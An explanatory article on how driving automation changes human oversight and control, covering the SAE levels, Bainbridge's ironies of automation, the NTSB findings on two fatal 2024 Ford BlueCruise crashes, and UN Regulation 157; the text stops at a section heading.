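# Human oversight and the loss of human control as driving and daily life are automated

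## Human control of a vehicle and how automation changes it

Driving automation is hardware and software that does some or all of the driving for a sustained part of a trip. Many new cars keep their lane and their distance from the car in front, and in some cities companies carry paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. All of these vehicles still involve people, as drivers, supervisors, standby drivers, remote advisers or passengers. Human oversight means that a person watches a machine's work and can correct it. How much control that person really has, and how much their oversight helps, depends on their role.

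A woman has a ten o'clock hospital appointment on the far side of her city. The quickest route is the motorway, where workers have closed a lane with cones.

A person driving a car without automation makes every decision herself, including any bad ones. She picks the time, the route and the lane. When she sees traffic cones blocking her lane, she judges the gap in the traffic beside her, slows down and merges.

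With partial automation, the car steers and sets its speed, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. She decides when to switch the system on. When she approaches traffic cones, she has to judge whether the system can handle them, early enough to intervene if it can't. This differs from the judgement she makes when merging because she has to predict what the system will do as well as what the traffic will do.

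Conditional automation allows a driver to look away from the road. Suppose she reads for twenty minutes on a motorway, making no driving decisions, and the car then approaches a closed lane that the system cannot handle. The system issues a takeover request, a signal to resume driving within a limited time. She has to put the book down, work out where she is and what the other cars are doing, and decide how to get past.

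A woman taking a robotaxi to a hospital enters the address and sits in the back. On the way, the car stops in front of traffic cones because its software can't find a way around them. Through what is called remote assistance, an employee in an office looks at the car's camera images and sends it a new path, and the software steers and brakes along it. The woman chose the destination and the time of the trip, and she can ask the car to let her out, but she may never learn that an employee helped.

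A car without a steering wheel or pedals gives the passenger the same choices as the robotaxi, except that nobody on board can drive it to the side of the road if the software and the remote help both fail.

### The SAE levels and the operational design domain

The usual terms for these arrangements come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard better known as J3016. SAE, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, issued the first version in 2014. The standard sorts driving automation into six levels according to who performs each part of the work.

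| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback when the system cannot go on | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | Conditional automation | System | System | A user ready to take over | Limited conditions |
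| 4 | High automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | Full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a human could drive |

The largest change in the human job comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the person in the driver's seat has to watch for hazards such as traffic cones, while at Level 3 they only have to notice a takeover request or an obvious failure such as a burst tyre. SAE International calls this receptivity and distinguishes it from monitoring, since a person can hear a telephone ring without having watched the telephone. The Level 3 system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. If the person never responds, the vehicle may be designed to stop in its lane.

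At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. This condition is a stable stop, on the shoulder if the car can get there and otherwise in the lane. In driverless operation, nobody in the vehicle has to drive or stand ready to take over. Levels 4 and 5 allow this, and the standard also provides for a Level 3 vehicle with a standby driver who takes over remotely.

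The SAE levels describe whichever function is switched on at the moment, so one car may run at Level 0 in a side street, Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 in a car park. They also describe the role that the design assigns to the person, regardless of what the person is doing. SAE International points out that a driver who has stopped watching the road still has the role of driver while neglecting it. Calling a system "Level 2" therefore doesn't establish that the person is performing the assigned role, or that the car is safe, since the standard sets no performance requirements. According to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, J3016 began with common terms for the technology and expanded over time to recognise human roles.

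The last column of the table refers to the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a manufacturer designs a system to work. A domain may be as wide as all motorways in fair weather or as narrow as one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Its limits are not always sharp. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 3 system that needs visible lane lines meets a short stretch where they have faded and continues by using a digital map and the vehicle ahead. It requests a takeover only when the lines later disappear for longer. At Level 3, people are therefore needed mostly at the edges of the domain, where conditions are changing. At Level 4, the domain limits where passengers can go, since a robotaxi will not take them to a hospital outside its service area.

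### Where to go, how to get there, how to move the car

Controlling a car involves several kinds of decision, and automation affects them differently. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) uses a division that the psychologist John Michon published in 1985. Strategic decisions concern the destination and route, and drivers make them over minutes or hours. Tactical decisions concern manoeuvres such as changing lane or crossing a junction, and drivers make them every few seconds to minutes. Operational control is the continuous steering, braking and accelerating that keeps the car in its lane and clear of the vehicle in front, with corrections that take from milliseconds to seconds.

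The SAE levels cover only the operational and tactical work. SAE International excludes the choice of destination and the timing of the trip from what it calls the dynamic driving task, so a Level 5 car can do all the driving while its user decides where to go. The woman in the robotaxi has given up operational and tactical control completely but still chooses the hospital. The same robotaxi gives a blind man who could never drive more strategic control, because he can go out at ten without first finding someone willing to take him.

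Strategic control can shrink too. SAE lists route selection among the functions that the operator of a driverless fleet may perform, so a company may choose the roads. Passengers also cannot choose destinations outside the service area. This kind of loss does not require automated driving, since a driver who follows whatever route a navigation app proposes has also handed over a strategic decision.

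The three levels also affect one another. Merat and colleagues observe that in manual driving, the way a driver steers and brakes affects which obstacles she meets, which in turn affect her route. A driver who notices brake lights half a mile ahead may leave the motorway one exit early. A passenger who is reading has the same right to change the route but much less reason to think of it.

### In the loop, on the loop and out of it

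The SAE levels describe the driver's assigned role. Researchers describe what the driver is actually doing with the word "loop", borrowed from control engineering, where it means the cycle of sensing a state, acting on it and sensing the result. By 2018, researchers were using the term inconsistently. Some called drivers out of the loop as soon as they let go of the wheel, while others reserved the phrase for drivers who had stopped paying attention. Merat and colleagues, a group from universities, carmakers and the American road-safety regulator, proposed definitions based on physical control and monitoring.

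A driver who physically controls the vehicle and monitors the situation is in the loop. One who has given up physical control but still monitors the situation is on the loop. One who is not monitoring is out of the loop, even if her hands are on the wheel, as when she daydreams while driving a car with no automation. Monitoring means understanding how the situation is likely to develop as well as watching the road. The group treats these states as a continuum. For example, a system that steers but lets the driver feel its corrections through the wheel keeps her partly in the loop.

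By these definitions, the woman is in the loop when she drives attentively by hand and on the loop when she properly supervises partial automation. With conditional automation she is out of the loop by design, and a takeover request requires her to return to it within seconds. Merat and colleagues thought further study was needed on whether people can do that safely without a period of monitoring first.

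In general debate about automated systems, people use "in the loop" more broadly, for anyone who perceives the situation and whose decisions shape what the machine does while it is acting. This includes the attentive supervisor, who does not steer until she intervenes, and the remote assistant who sends the robotaxi its path. People usually mean this broader sense when they ask for a human in the loop.

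The first evidence that being out of the loop does harm came from aviation. Experiments in the 1970s and 1980s found that pilots who had left the manual control loop were slower to detect changes in how an aircraft handled, and recovered less well. For cars, Louw, Madigan and colleagues (2016), in *Were they in the loop during automated driving?*, describe two ways automation can impair drivers. It can induce passive fatigue, which weakens their ability to detect and respond to a critical event, and they may take up other activities that distract them from monitoring. Consistent with this, studies of eye movements find that drivers look less at the road centre as automation increases. In 2018, however, Merat and colleagues called the claim that automation compromises drivers' responses common but "without concrete evidence". They wanted to see whether the findings from other fields held on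 real roads and over longer periods of use.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The reason to expect trouble predates these cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) asked what happens to chemical plant operators and aircraft pilots once a computer does most of their work. Her argument still underlies most discussion of the subject.

The designer regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and tries to remove the operator from the system. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which the designer may have provided little support. The operator nearly always still has to monitor the automatic system, and to take over or summon help when it goes wrong.

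Taking over from an automated system requires skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills decay without practice, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent his time monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced one. When he has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so he ought to be more skilled and less busy than average.

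Knowledge fades in the same way. People quickly recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also keep a running picture of what the plant is doing and is about to do. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture. An operator who must act at once has to act without it, as does the woman who looks up from her book on the motorway and has only seconds to respond.

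Bainbridge thought operators could not keep an up-to-date picture of the system just by watching closely. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

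Companies install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then tell the operator to monitor it. If the computer weighs more factors than he can, and does so faster, he cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. Her last irony is that the systems that least often need human intervention may need the greatest investment in operator training, because ordinary work no longer gives operators any practice.

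Bainbridge recommended that machines shut themselves down where doing so is simple and cheap. Where it is not, operators need regular hands-on control or simulator practice. She also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until recovery is impossible. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) describe an irony, in Bainbridge's sense, as a solution that enlarges the problem it was meant to reduce. Their paper, *The ironies of 'human factors'*, applies her idea to the human factors profession, which had adopted it but still relies on training, procedures, design and more automation.

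Bainbridge's argument about chemical plants applies to cars more strongly in some ways and less strongly in others. A plant operator has professional training and sometimes several minutes to think, while a motorist has no simulator practice and much less time. But a car can usually stop, unlike an aircraft in flight, and the minimal risk condition is close to the automatic shutdown that Bainbridge recommended. Owners who use partial automation only on motorways also still drive by hand in town. Researchers have since measured loss of skill in other settings, including medicine, but evidence from control rooms cannot show how much skill drivers lose.

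The argument also does not establish whether automation makes a task more dangerous overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver meets 1,000 hazards and mishandles 10. A system that handles 950 of them correctly leaves her 50. If lack of practice and attention has made her ten times more likely to mishandle a hazard, she mishandles 5 of those, half as many as before. A system that handles only 800 leaves her 200, of which she mishandles 20. At 900, the total is the same as without automation. This calculation favours automation because it assumes the system makes no unnoticed errors in the hazards it handles. It also assumes that her skill stays the same however rarely she intervenes, whereas Bainbridge's point is that people get worse at intervening as they do it less often.

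### Complacency, automation bias and overreliance

People often confuse three terms for human error around automation. Overreliance, the broadest, means depending on automation beyond what it can do, usually by failing to monitor it. Complacency is overreliance that comes from too much trust. For example, a driver whose car has kept its lane without fault for six months assumes it will do so today and looks at her phone. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the other evidence warrants. It can lead a driver to follow a wrong instruction, such as a navigation app's direction to turn into a closed road. It can also lead her to fail to respond to traffic cones she can see because no warning has sounded.

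SAE International classes overreliance due to complacency as misuse or abuse of the system and lists user monitoring as a countermeasure. In practice, this means a driver monitoring system, which uses cameras or sensors to estimate whether the driver is attending to the road and warns them if they are not. Calling overreliance "misuse" places the fault with the driver. Bainbridge's account gives reason to qualify that judgment because, in her view, designers should expect inattention from anyone who has little to do except wait for a rare failure.

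### Control and safety as separate questions

Whether automation reduces a person's agency or meaningful control is a different question from whether that person still steers the vehicle. Agency is the capacity to set goals, choose how to pursue them and act on those choices. Meaningful human control applies to the whole arrangement of people and technology. It requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and its behaviour to be traceable to a person who can answer for it.

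Keeping a person in the loop may make driving safer, but it can also add expense, delay and inconvenience. Remote assistants must be paid, and a car waiting for one to answer may hold up the traffic behind it. A driver who has to watch the road cannot read or sleep, which may be why she wanted the automation.

Control and safety sometimes conflict, as in the SAE scheme. At Levels 1 to 3, the system disengages immediately when the user asks. At Levels 4 and 5, it may delay disengaging, and SAE International allows a manufacturer to prevent the user from taking over the fallback "in order to reduce crash risk". A passenger who cannot seize the wheel in a panic has less control but may well be safer. A supervisor who has been told to watch, but who cannot see the failure coming or react in time, adds to the cost of the trip without adding much safety. Her presence is also poor evidence that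 anyone is in control.

People may also value control for reasons that have little to do with results. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She linked this to how much a skill matters to the person who has it, and to the misery of a job that is very boring but carries great responsibility. A motorist who likes to drive may value control for similar reasons. But her driving also puts road workers at risk, and they have no say in whether she or the software steers.

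## The two Ford BlueCruise crashes and the driver who must keep watching

In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es ran into stationary vehicles on American motorways at more than 70 mph. The crashes happened eight days apart and killed three people. Both cars were using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation, in a mode that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep watching the road. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

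The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends changes, but does not assign blame. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), reconstructs both crashes from data the cars recorded, including where each driver was looking.

BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front, with lane centring, which steers. The hands-free mode works only on motorways that Ford has approved, at up to 80 mph. The cars also had a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which are separate from BlueCruise and can work when it is off.

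### San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston along Interstate 10, following navigation directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane ahead of him. The road was straight, dry and lit, and he had a clear view of the Honda for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at his speed. At least some of its rear lights were probably on. Another driver had avoided the Honda shortly before by quickly changing lanes.

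The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, on a road with a 70 mph limit, and the Honda's driver died. "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," the Ford driver told police. The NTSB could not determine why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver is impaired.

The Ford warned its driver to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before. Each warning meant he had been looking away continuously for at least five seconds and possibly eight. In the last five seconds, which the car recorded in detail, he looked at the central screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2 before hitting the Honda.

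He watched the road for a total of one second in those five seconds. The NTSB adds the glances that set off the two warnings and calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before impact. That 30-second window should be slightly longer, because the glance that set off the first warning must have begun at least 34 seconds before impact.

### What braking could have done

The glance record makes it possible to estimate when the driver could still have stopped. At 74.7 mph, a car covers 33.4 metres each second, so the distance left at the start of each glance is 33.4 metres times the seconds remaining.

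The estimate needs two assumptions. The first is that the car brakes at 1 g, or 9.81 metres per second squared, the rate the NTSB uses for a car like this on a dry, level road. At that rate the Ford needs 33.4² ÷ (2 × 9.81), or about 57 metres, to stop once the brakes are fully on.

The second assumption is how long the driver takes to react. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, which the NTSB cites, hazards appeared just after drivers looked up from a display inside the car. Drivers who had glanced at the display for less than 1.1 seconds took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond, and none crashed. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, the average rose to 2 seconds and some drivers crashed. The San Antonio driver's longer glances at the screen were between or near these two lengths, so the table uses both reaction times.

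| Moment | Time to impact | Distance left | Result with 1.5 s reaction | Result with 2 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second warning | 8.0 s | 267 m | Stops easily | Stops easily |
| First glance at the road | 3.6 s | 120 m | Stops 13 m short | Hits at about 18 mph |
| Second glance | 1.6 s | 53 m | Hits at about 72 mph | Hits before braking |
| Third glance | 0.2 s | 7 m | Hits before braking | Hits before braking |

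The first glance therefore came at almost the last moment he could have stopped in his lane. By the second glance, even a driver who reacted instantly would have hit the Honda at about 18 mph.

The results for the first glance depend heavily on how hard the car brakes. At 0.8 g instead of 1 g, the car would have hit the Honda at about 9 mph with the shorter reaction time and 37 mph with the longer one. Even at those speeds, braking after the first glance would probably have saved the Honda driver's life. The NTSB cites an analysis of American crash data in which the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

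This assumes that the driver recognised a stationary car as soon as he looked up, which is optimistic for a glance of 0.4 seconds. A distant car has to grow visibly larger before a driver can tell that it isn't moving, and people are poor at spotting what they don't expect. Wolfe and colleagues found in the laboratory that people could detect hazards from less than half a second of video when half of the road scenes contained one. Kosovicheva and colleagues put hazards in only 1% of scenes, and people missed 57% of the sudden, obvious ones. A car parked in the middle lane of a quiet motorway is closer to the rare hazards in the second study.

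The second warning gave the driver plenty of time to stop. Even if he had taken two seconds to react, braking at less than a third of the assumed force would have been enough. He needed to keep looking at the road long enough to understand what was there, but three seconds later he was looking at the screen.

### Philadelphia

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford north on Interstate 95 through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed both men, the Prius driver as he stood beside the Elantra and the Elantra driver as he was getting out.

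Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the Ford warned its driver to look at the road. Its driver monitoring system recorded her as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. A still image from two seconds before impact shows her upright with her eyes open, her forearms on the steering wheel and one hand around a dark rectangular object. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using a phone. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, and investigators could not examine the phone for other uses.

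She had also been drinking. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at the time of the crash at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, based on a hospital test about three and a half hours later. Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08. A blood test also found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, but regular users can have a similar level long after the effects have passed.

The car's sensors did little better. The combined radar and camera system registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was about 15 metres away. The detection had a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking requires a 5. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to react.

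The car's speed left less time to react, but the driver may still have been able to stop. The shape of the road allowed a driver to see the Elantra from at least 160 metres away, which was about five seconds at 71 mph and nearly eight at 45 mph. With a two-second reaction and 1 g of braking, a driver needs about 115 metres to stop from 71 mph and 61 metres from 45 mph, so on an empty road an attentive driver could have stopped from either speed.

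A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped cars and crashed into the barriers beyond them. If the Genesis blocked the Ford driver's view of the Elantra until less than about 3.6 seconds before the Ford hit it, no driver could have stopped in time at 71 mph. The module that recorded traffic ahead kept only two seconds of data, so the NTSB could not tell when the view cleared.

### Alcohol, speed, distraction and the system

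| Factor | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | No sign in the Ford driver; the Honda driver had 0.326 g/dL | Ford driver at an estimated 0.14–0.19 g/dL |
| Speed | About 5 mph over the limit | About 27 mph over the limit |
| Distraction | Navigation screen | Probably a phone |
| Warnings to look at the road | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Emergency braking | On, but did not act | On, but did not act |

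The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the driver's failure to respond. In San Antonio, it attributed this failure to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation. It listed the system's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the road as contributing factors. In Philadelphia, it attributed the failure to alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. It listed the driver's speed and Ford's failure to link BlueCruise properly to the car's speed-limit function as contributing factors.

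The San Antonio crash is better evidence about partial automation than the Philadelphia crash. The San Antonio driver was close to the speed limit and apparently sober, although police judged sobriety from a roadside evaluation, not a blood test. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, holding a phone and driving 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, and might well have crashed in a car with no automation.

Ford's design still contributed in Philadelphia. BlueCruise allowed the driver to go hands-free through a work zone at that speed. The car's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control reads speed limits and adjusts the car's speed, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it. The NTSB inferred from her speed that this function was off. Even with it on, she could have set it to allow 20 mph over the limit, or 65 mph in the 45 mph work zone.

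The NTSB could not interview either Ford driver, so it inferred overreliance in both cases from what the drivers did. For the San Antonio driver, it also considered his familiarity with the car, which he had owned from new and driven for nearly 12,000 miles. Because people also look at navigation screens in ordinary cars, showing that automation made the difference requires comparing how drivers behave with and without it.

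The software's behaviour was less surprising than the drivers'. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle unless the sensors have already detected that vehicle moving. Ford chose this design because radar and cameras can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect this generation of emergency braking to respond to a stationary car at night and at high speed.

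That is a defensible engineering choice, but the supervisor has to know about it. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but it does not mention the 65 mph threshold. An owner who had read the whole manual and often watched the car slow for traffic could reasonably have expected it to slow for the Honda.

### How the monitoring system counted both drivers as attentive

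A camera on top of the Ford's steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. The software divides the driver's surroundings into zones, such as the instruments, the central screen and the windscreen, and counts the driver as attentive only when they are looking at the windscreen. If the driver looks elsewhere for five straight seconds, the car displays a warning and usually sounds a chime, though the chime comes three seconds after the warning if the driver is looking at the instruments. If the driver does not look up, the warnings become more urgent, and eventually the car brakes to a crawl or a stop.

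The weakness was that any look at the windscreen that the system detected for at least 0.2 seconds reset the five-second count to zero. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 of every 5 seconds indefinitely without a warning. The San Antonio driver's glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds each restarted the count, though they were too short for him to respond to the Honda. For those five seconds, the system rated him attentive with medium to high confidence.

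Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, sets stricter requirements for its top rating. The car must warn the driver after three seconds of looking away, and also when shorter glances add up to 10 seconds within any 30. Only a look at the road lasting two seconds resets the total. The San Antonio driver looked away for at least 9 seconds, and perhaps 12 or more, between the start of the glance that triggered his second warning and the impact. The European rule might therefore have produced another warning. But the detailed record doesn't cover the three seconds after the second warning, when he could have looked ahead for long enough to reset the total.

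In Philadelphia the problem was the phone's position. The camera points up at the driver's face from behind the wheel, so an object held between the top of the wheel and the windscreen is out of its view. In November 2024, investigators tested this in a parked Mach-E at a Ford site in Michigan. They matched the seat, the steering column and the driver's posture to the image from the crash. They asked a volunteer to look at several marked points, with and without a phone in his hands, and noted which zone the system assigned to each look.

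The system classed him as looking at the instruments when he looked at the top of the steering wheel with no phone there, but as looking through the windscreen when he looked at a phone held in the same place, whether upright or sideways. It generally recognised looks just below the windscreen as off the road, so the error was specific to the raised phone.

The test used one man, three inches taller than the driver in the crash, in a stationary car. It showed that a driver could read a phone in that position without getting a warning, but not that she was doing so, and the NTSB concluded only that the system "would have permitted" it. The system was also not designed to detect alcohol or drowsiness. Ford has a separate feature that detects drowsiness from unsteady steering, so it works only when the driver is steering.

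Even so, the camera was an improvement on the earlier systems of some other carmakers, which inferred attention from the force of the driver's hands on the wheel. The first fatal partial-automation crash that the NTSB investigated happened near Williston, Florida, in 2016. The driver had his Tesla's Autopilot system on for 37 minutes, during which the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

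### How supervising changes drivers' attention

Field studies support the suspicion that drivers pay less attention when partial automation is on. Several groups have recorded people in ordinary traffic and found that they use phones and screens more, and look away from the road for longer, with the system on than when they drive by hand. Part of the difference may arise because drivers tend to switch the system on where driving is easy, and they might look away more on those roads anyway.

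Other results are harder to explain that way. In 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published a four-week field trial by Reagan and colleagues. Later systems, which could steer for longer without interruption, led drivers to do considerably more besides driving than earlier ones from the same carmaker. This fits Bainbridge's argument about control rooms, since drivers gave less attention to the systems that needed less help.

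A 2024 IIHS survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli covered regular users of partial automation from three manufacturers. In all three groups, users said they were more likely to do other things while using the system than while driving manually, and they believed it was safer to do so. All of the systems required constant supervision, but the share of users who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer.

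Warnings have a limited effect on such habits. Mueller and colleagues (2025) studied everyday use of a system that requires hands on the wheel, and found that drivers received a first warning for taking their hands off every 3.2 miles on average. At motorway speed, that is about one every three minutes. The NTSB treats this as evidence that people will not use a system as its manual instructs. The frequent warnings could also mean that some drivers treated them as a routine cue to touch the wheel.

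All of this concerns drivers who look away. A 2018 test-track study by Victor and colleagues is more troubling because some drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle. They had seen it but expected the car to handle it. A test track may encourage this, since people can assume researchers will keep them safe. Still, an eye-tracking camera would not have flagged these drivers, and a stricter rule about glances would not have helped them.

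A driver who is on the loop has to understand the situation as well as watch the road. A driver monitoring system's camera can check whether her eyes point at the road, but not whether she has understood that the car ahead is stationary or that her own car will not brake for it.

One response is to give the driver more to do. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) describe a steering system that yields more easily to the driver's hands. It holds the lane less precisely, and because drivers can feel this, they are less inclined to leave everything to the car. On this account, slightly worse automation could improve supervision. But the benefit depends on keeping hands on the wheel, so it is not available in the hands-free mode that Ford sells by subscription.

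### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

The best evidence the NTSB cites does not show that partial automation prevents more crashes than it causes, which might have justified some loss of driver attention. In a 2024 study for the IIHS, Cicchino compared the crash rates of 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs that had partial automation with those of the same or similar models that had only crash avoidance features. After she controlled for factors such as headlight quality, the cars with partial automation did not crash less often. She concluded that partial automation is mainly a convenience.

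By contrast, several studies have found that collision warnings and automatic emergency braking reduce crashes. A buyer can have both without partial automation, so a carmaker cannot count their benefit as a benefit of hands-free driving.

Cicchino's study is limited because its cars are older than the Mach-E and had less capable systems. It also compares cars that have the feature with cars that don't, so it includes all the miles driven with the feature switched off. An effect confined to motorway trips, good or bad, could therefore be hard to detect. Nobody has demonstrated a benefit, but the study doesn't rule one out.

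The relevant test of BlueCruise's safety is how people actually drive with it, compared with how the same people drive without it. A defender of the system could argue that both drivers broke rules they had accepted, and that an attentive driver is safer with BlueCruise than without it. The second claim is plausible, since the driver and the system can each catch what the other misses. But if the system makes people less attentive, comparing only attentive drivers leaves out the main danger.

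A carmaker cannot establish how safe its system is by pointing to many miles driven with few deaths, either. Hands-free BlueCruise works only on approved motorways, which have no junctions, pedestrians or oncoming traffic, so it should be compared with manual driving on the same kind of road in similar weather and traffic. Drivers also take over when conditions become difficult, which moves some of the most dangerous miles into the manual total. The manufacturer also needs a complete count of crashes.

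Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an internet forum that Ford staff read. It learned of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when the NTSB called. Ford collects data wirelessly from its cars, but the data did not include whether the airbags had gone off.

The same gap affects the national figures. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires manufacturers to report a serious crash if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of it. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford reported 35. These counts don't show which company's cars are safer, because they don't account for how many cars each company has on the road or how far people drive them with the system on. Tesla's cars also alert the company to crashes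 automatically, and 83% of its reports came from these alerts. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes involving other makes.

Federal concern about supervised automation has nonetheless focused mainly on Tesla. Before the Ford cases, the NTSB had investigated four crashes of Teslas with partial automation in use, and in each it found that the driver was inattentive because they relied too heavily on the system. In one of them, a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on his phone. After that crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's system for safety defects. The NTSB lists the request as still open, with an acceptable response so far.

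### The NTSB's recommendations

The NTSB (2026) called for stronger standards and federal oversight when it announced its findings in March 2026. Its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said carmakers and regulators were responsible for making sure these systems keep all road users safe.

The recommendations address the failures in the two crashes. Ford should change its monitoring system so that it adds up short glances, distinguishes looking at a phone from looking at the road, and warns sooner. Ford should also stop drivers from using BlueCruise with emergency braking turned off, and restrict how far they can exceed the speed limit. NHTSA should require similar monitoring in all new cars with partial automation, along with crash data recording and automatic notification of the manufacturer. The Department of Transportation should issue design guidelines for these systems, including maximum speeds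 that match what the systems can detect.

The NTSB (2026) sent these recommendations in letters dated 14 April and asked for replies within 90 days. It cannot compel anyone to adopt them, and its earlier requests had made slow progress. In 2017 it asked for standard crash data from automated systems. NHTSA planned a step towards a rule requiring such data in 2024 and dropped it in 2025. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop driver monitoring standards together. By July 2025 NHTSA was reporting that SAE had shown little interest and that NHTSA could write the standards alone.

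Rules on alcohol are also late. A 2021 law gave the government until November 2024 to issue a rule requiring impaired-driving technology in all new passenger cars. NHTSA missed the deadline. It published a plan to finish analysing public comments by November 2026, but gave no date for the rule. The European Union made distraction warning systems compulsory in new models in 2024 and in all new cars in July 2026.

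An American rule addresses the cars' failure to brake by requiring most new cars, from September 2029, to be able to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, by day and by night. A car that met this standard and was travelling at the 45 mph limit would have had to stop before hitting the Elantra in Philadelphia, regardless of where its driver was looking. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, the rule requires only that the brakes come on before impact, and doesn't specify how much they must slow the car.

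The recommendations do not directly change anything for cars like the two that crashed. Both recommendations to Ford apply to new vehicles, so they do not call for changes to the monitoring system in cars the company has already sold.

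## UN Regulation 157 and the driver who may look away until called

Conditional automation removes the driver's duty to watch the road, a duty both Ford drivers neglected. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations apply well beyond Europe, issued the first international rules for such systems. The rules took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, suited to traffic jams. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a record of the regulation's versions, the limit rose to 130 km/h in January 2023. UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157* lists 57 parties, which do not include the United States.

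UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving a car with an automated lane keeping system, which steers and controls speed for long periods without the driver's input. A 2025 supplement to the 2023 version restricted lane changes to roads where the system can handle the speed of an approaching vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs mentions no change to the time limits in its summary of the supplement.

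### When the driver may stop watching

The regulation covers the car and leaves the driver's conduct to national traffic law, so a country can approve the car and still forbid its driver to read while the system is driving. But UNECE plainly expected drivers to do other things, because it included rules for films and other entertainment on the car's own screens.

The driver can activate the system only on a road that bars pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. She must be in her seat with her belt fastened, and the weather and the road must suit the system.

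The driver must also stay available to take over. The car has to detect at least two signs of this within the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls. If it can't, it warns her immediately, and it must issue a takeover request if the warning has continued for 15 seconds. It also issues a request if she unbuckles her belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. She can read a book but can't climb into the back, and the car should detect if she falls asleep.

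In return, the system has to do more than BlueCruise did. It must handle every situation that arises while it is on, including its own failures, and be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any operating speed. Ford did not promise this for its cruise control above 65 mph. For situations without a specific test, UNECE requires the system to limit risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could.

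### From the takeover request to the stop

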